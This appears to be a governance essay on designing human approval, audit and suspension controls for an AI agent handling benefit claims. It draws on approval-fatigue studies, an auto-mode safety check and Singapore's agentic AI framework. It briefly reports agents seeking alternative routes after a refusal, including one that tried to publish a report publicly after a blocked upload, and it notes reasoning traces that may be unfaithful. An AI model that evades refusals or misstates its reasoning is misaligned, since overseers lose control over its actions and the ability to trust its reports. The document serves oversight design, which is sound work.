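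Suppose the agency asks an agent to put right the warehouse worker's wrongly refused claim. The agent has to read her file, work out her regular income, pay the arrears and write to her, which might take 40 actions. If an official must approve every action, one claim produces 40 requests, and 100 such claims a month produce 4,000.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each action has a 0.5% chance of a mistake that spoils the result, a task of 40 actions goes wrong about 18% of the time (1 − 0.995^40). The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an invented inventory figure that causes later steps to order too much or too little stock.

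A step can also look harmless until another one follows it. Suppose the agent opens the file of a different applicant with the same surname, which changes no records. It copies that person's income into its notes, where anyone could correct it, and then drafts a letter from the notes. If the letter goes out, the agency has told the warehouse worker what a stranger earns. An official approving each step separately would have little reason to object until she saw the letter, and she would catch the error only if she checked whose income it quoted.

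### How people supervise agents

Most of the available figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. In the February 2026 study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, though it says they may instead be attempting harder tasks. The figures cannot show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

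Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic could see each action only in isolation, so it couldn't identify harmful combinations of actions.

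Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Most permission requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so the 97% figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, or they may just have more opinions about it.

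An experiment in the same article provides stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

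The testers would also have added very little as a second check. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic measured its own product and published the results to justify replacing manual approval. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, and they knew someone was evaluating them. The experiment also doesn't show how often the automated check would block a harmless command. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but he points to the 11% that the automated check missed and asks for independent confirmation. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

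Even Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Independent evidence of approval fatigue

Independent researchers have found the same problem, mostly by asking people about it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports on interviews and a survey in which software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. Software that treats a long run of approvals as a sign of trust may therefore be relying on approvals from people who had grown tired of reviewing.

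*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports concerning agents and people's files. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent take every action without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the request did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. People usually write reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers do not show how often approval fails.

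Researchers have less evidence on how quickly attention declines. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, still lists as a hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session. Anthropic measured the fall from 17% to 5% itself, though the result is consistent with what practitioners told the independent researchers.

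*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents. They found that users often had to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated review they could not inspect. An organisation that designs its own checkpoints can instead require approval only for the actions that matter most.

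### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

The agency can set up approval for an agent in five steps:

1. **Sort the actions.** For each type, staff record whether the agency can undo its effects and how far they reach: the agent's working folder, the agency's other systems, or people outside.
2. **Allow routine actions within written limits.** The limits name the files the agent may open, the systems it may change and the amounts it may spend.
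3. **Hold irreversible or external actions for approval.**
4. **Review samples of complete action records.**
5. **Give someone the power to suspend the agent and withdraw its access.**

An action, like a decision, can be easy to undo even when its effects are not. IMDA's framework includes a case study from Dayos, a company whose agent handles 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer. These include password resets and requests for access, which Dayos classes as fully reversible. A reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. But if the agent gives the wrong person access to confidential files, that person may read them before the audit, and cancelling the access will not undo the disclosure. The benefits agency should treat any disclosure of personal data as irreversible.

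The limits have to cover totals as well as single actions. An agent that may pay up to $100 without approval could settle a $2,000 debt in 20 payments without ever requesting approval. The agency therefore needs to limit the total paid per claim and per day.

IMDA recommends enforcing limits through access controls rather than written instructions, which the agent may ignore or lose track of. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, also want controls that do not depend on the agent's self-restraint. If the agent has no access to other applicants' files, it can't copy their incomes into a letter.

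A refusal should cover every way of reaching the same outcome. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents by design look for another route after someone denies a request. Anthropic describes an agent in its own offices that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. The automated check blocked the attempt. If an official refuses to let the benefits agent email an employer, the software should also block a letter, a text message or a web form to the same employer.

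An approval should cover one exact action, including its recipient, amount and wording. If the agent changes any of these afterwards, the software should request a new approval.

### Forty actions, three approvals

The warehouse worker's claim shows how the sorting works. The numbers are illustrative.

| Action | Number | Can the agency undo it? | Reach | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open her application, payslips and tax record, and the benefit rules | 22 | Nothing to undo | Her file and the rules only | Allowed |
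| Calculate income, write notes and draft letters | 12 | Yes, from earlier versions | Working folder | Allowed |
| Update reminders and the status of the case | 3 | Yes | The agency's case system | Allowed |
| Email her employer about the holiday payment | 1 | No | Outside | Approval |
| Pay $2,000 in arrears | 1 | Only partly | Outside | Approval |
| Send the new decision letter | 1 | No | Outside | Approval |

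The agent reads the file and proposes emailing the employer to ask whether the holiday payment was a one-off. The email would reveal that the worker has applied for housing support, and nobody could undo that disclosure. The official refuses the request and phones the worker, who confirms that the payment was for unused holiday.

The agent then recalculates her income and asks to make the payment and send the letter. The official sees both requests together, so she can check that the amounts match. Each figure links to its source document, so the official could also notice if the letter contained someone else's income.

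At ten minutes each, the three approvals take half an hour per claim, or 50 hours a month for 100 claims. If the agency spread the same 50 hours over all 4,000 requests, the official would have 45 seconds for each. She may still tire if she handles many claims in a row, so the agency should limit her total load as it does for other reviewers.

Approving more of the 40 actions would not help the agency meet its legal duties either. Any legal requirement for a person to be involved applies to the decision on the claim, and an official who approved the opening of 22 documents would not have reviewed that decision.

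The agency could also have an official approve the agent's plan at the start, which would be useful for an unfamiliar task. Approving the plan should not authorise the later payment or letter, because the agent can revise its plan after every result.

### Evidence that does not come from the agent

Suppose the agent's request reads "Pay $2,000 in arrears to the applicant's verified account". If the agent took the account number from the wrong file, the request will be worded just as clearly and confidently as a correct one. An official who relies on it learns only what the agent concluded, and that conclusion often rests on the mistake she is supposed to find.

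The agent's account of its reasoning has the same weakness. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what it does.

An agent can explain in plain language what it is asking the user to approve. IMDA's case study of CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, includes a long command for copying a database. The system adds an explanation that the command makes a backup and leaves the original unchanged. The explanation is far easier to read than the command, but it comes from the system that is asking for permission, and a user who can't read the command can't check whether the explanation is accurate.

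The approver therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from the agent. For the payment, the agency's software can show the account number from its own records next to the one in the request, and a separate calculator can work out the arrears from the payslips. For the letter, she should see the exact text and address that will go out rather than the agent's summary. For a change to many files, ordinary software can first run the command on a copy and list the files that changed.

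A second AI agent can also look for problems, as IMDA suggests. But in Yorke's experiment, eight versions of one model often made the same mistake, so a second agent built on the same model as the first may repeat its mistake rather than catch it.

A person who examines an agent's action itself can still stop it if it is harmful. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 *Incident Report* describes a human maintainer who refused to accept an agent's malicious code.

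### Reviewing complete action records

Nobody approves the other 37 actions in advance, so the agency has to sample them afterwards. It should sample whole tasks rather than single actions. If two steps in a task combine to cause harm, a random 10% sample of actions will include both only 1% of the time, while a random 10% sample of tasks, each read from beginning to end, will include both 10% of the time.

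The agency's own software should record every action, its result, every refusal and every approval, in a place the agent cannot change. Dayos's reviewers audit a "reasoning chain" and a confidence score that accompany each action. Those may help explain a mistake, but the reviewer should first read the record of what the agent did.

She should also look for actions that were permitted but unnecessary. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents can stay within their permissions while going beyond the task. The benefits agent is allowed to open everything in the warehouse worker's file, but it doesn't need to read a letter about her health to correct a payslip error. Such cases show where the agency should tighten the written limits.

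Besides the random sample, reviewers could read every task that had a refused request or took far more actions than usual. A claim that takes 90 actions instead of the usual 40 may be complicated, or the agent may have spent the extra 50 trying to get around an obstacle.

The agency can test its approvers with seeded errors too, such as a request to pay an unknown account. Anthropic's vendor changed only the text on the screen, so approving a request never ran anything dangerous. The agency's test requests should be equally harmless.

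### Suspending the agent and withdrawing its access

Telling an agent to stop may not be enough, because it may have already scheduled a payment or started other agents that are still working. Whoever suspends it should also be able to cancel its logins and passwords, those of any agents it started, and every approved action that has not yet been carried out.

It is much easier to cut off an agent and trace its actions if it has its own account. IMDA recommends a unique identity for each agent, linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and a central register of all agents and their permissions. If the benefits agent works through an official's login, the agency cannot cut off the agent without locking out the official, and it cannot tell from the log which of them did what.

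The agency also has to handle tasks that a suspension leaves unfinished. If it suspends the agent between the payment and the letter, the warehouse worker receives $2,000 without an explanation. The software should list every open task with its last completed action, so that an official can finish it by hand. The written rules on who may order a halt and who may restart the system apply to agents too.

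Some suspensions should be automatic, because an agent can take many actions before anyone notices a problem. Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval if the agent cannot make progress after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The benefits agency could choose a stricter rule and pause the task after three refusals, until an official finds out what the agent was trying to do.

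### Singapore's approval points

Singapore's government launched the first version of IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by its digital ministry. Version 1.5 followed in May, and IMDA updated it in June. It recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

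- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare or legal matters
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount

All three held actions in the warehouse worker's claim qualify as irreversible, so they would be held under either the framework or the agency's sorting. But the framework also covers cases that sorting by reversibility and reach can miss. A refusal is formally easy to reverse, but somebody can lose her home because of it, so the agency should hold high-stakes decisions whatever their other grades. Unusual behaviour is also a useful reason to hold an action, because it depends on what the agent is doing at the time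 and not only on the type of action.

Canada's guide on agentic AI, by contrast, recommends confirmation by default and exempts only low-impact actions that are trivially reversible. That is safer for actions nobody thought of when writing the list. IMDA partly addresses this problem by suggesting that the software deny any new kind of action that has no approval policy, and any request when the human supervisor is unreachable.

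IMDA also advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear. For high-risk actions, it suggests asking the approver to justify her decision in writing, whether she approves or rejects, so that approval is not the easier choice.

To check whether approvers are still paying attention, IMDA suggests monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. As with other reviewers, these figures can reveal a problem but cannot measure how many harmful requests the approvers let through. The framework's section on human oversight sets no limit on how many requests one person should handle, so the benefits agency would have to set its own, using the results of its planted requests.
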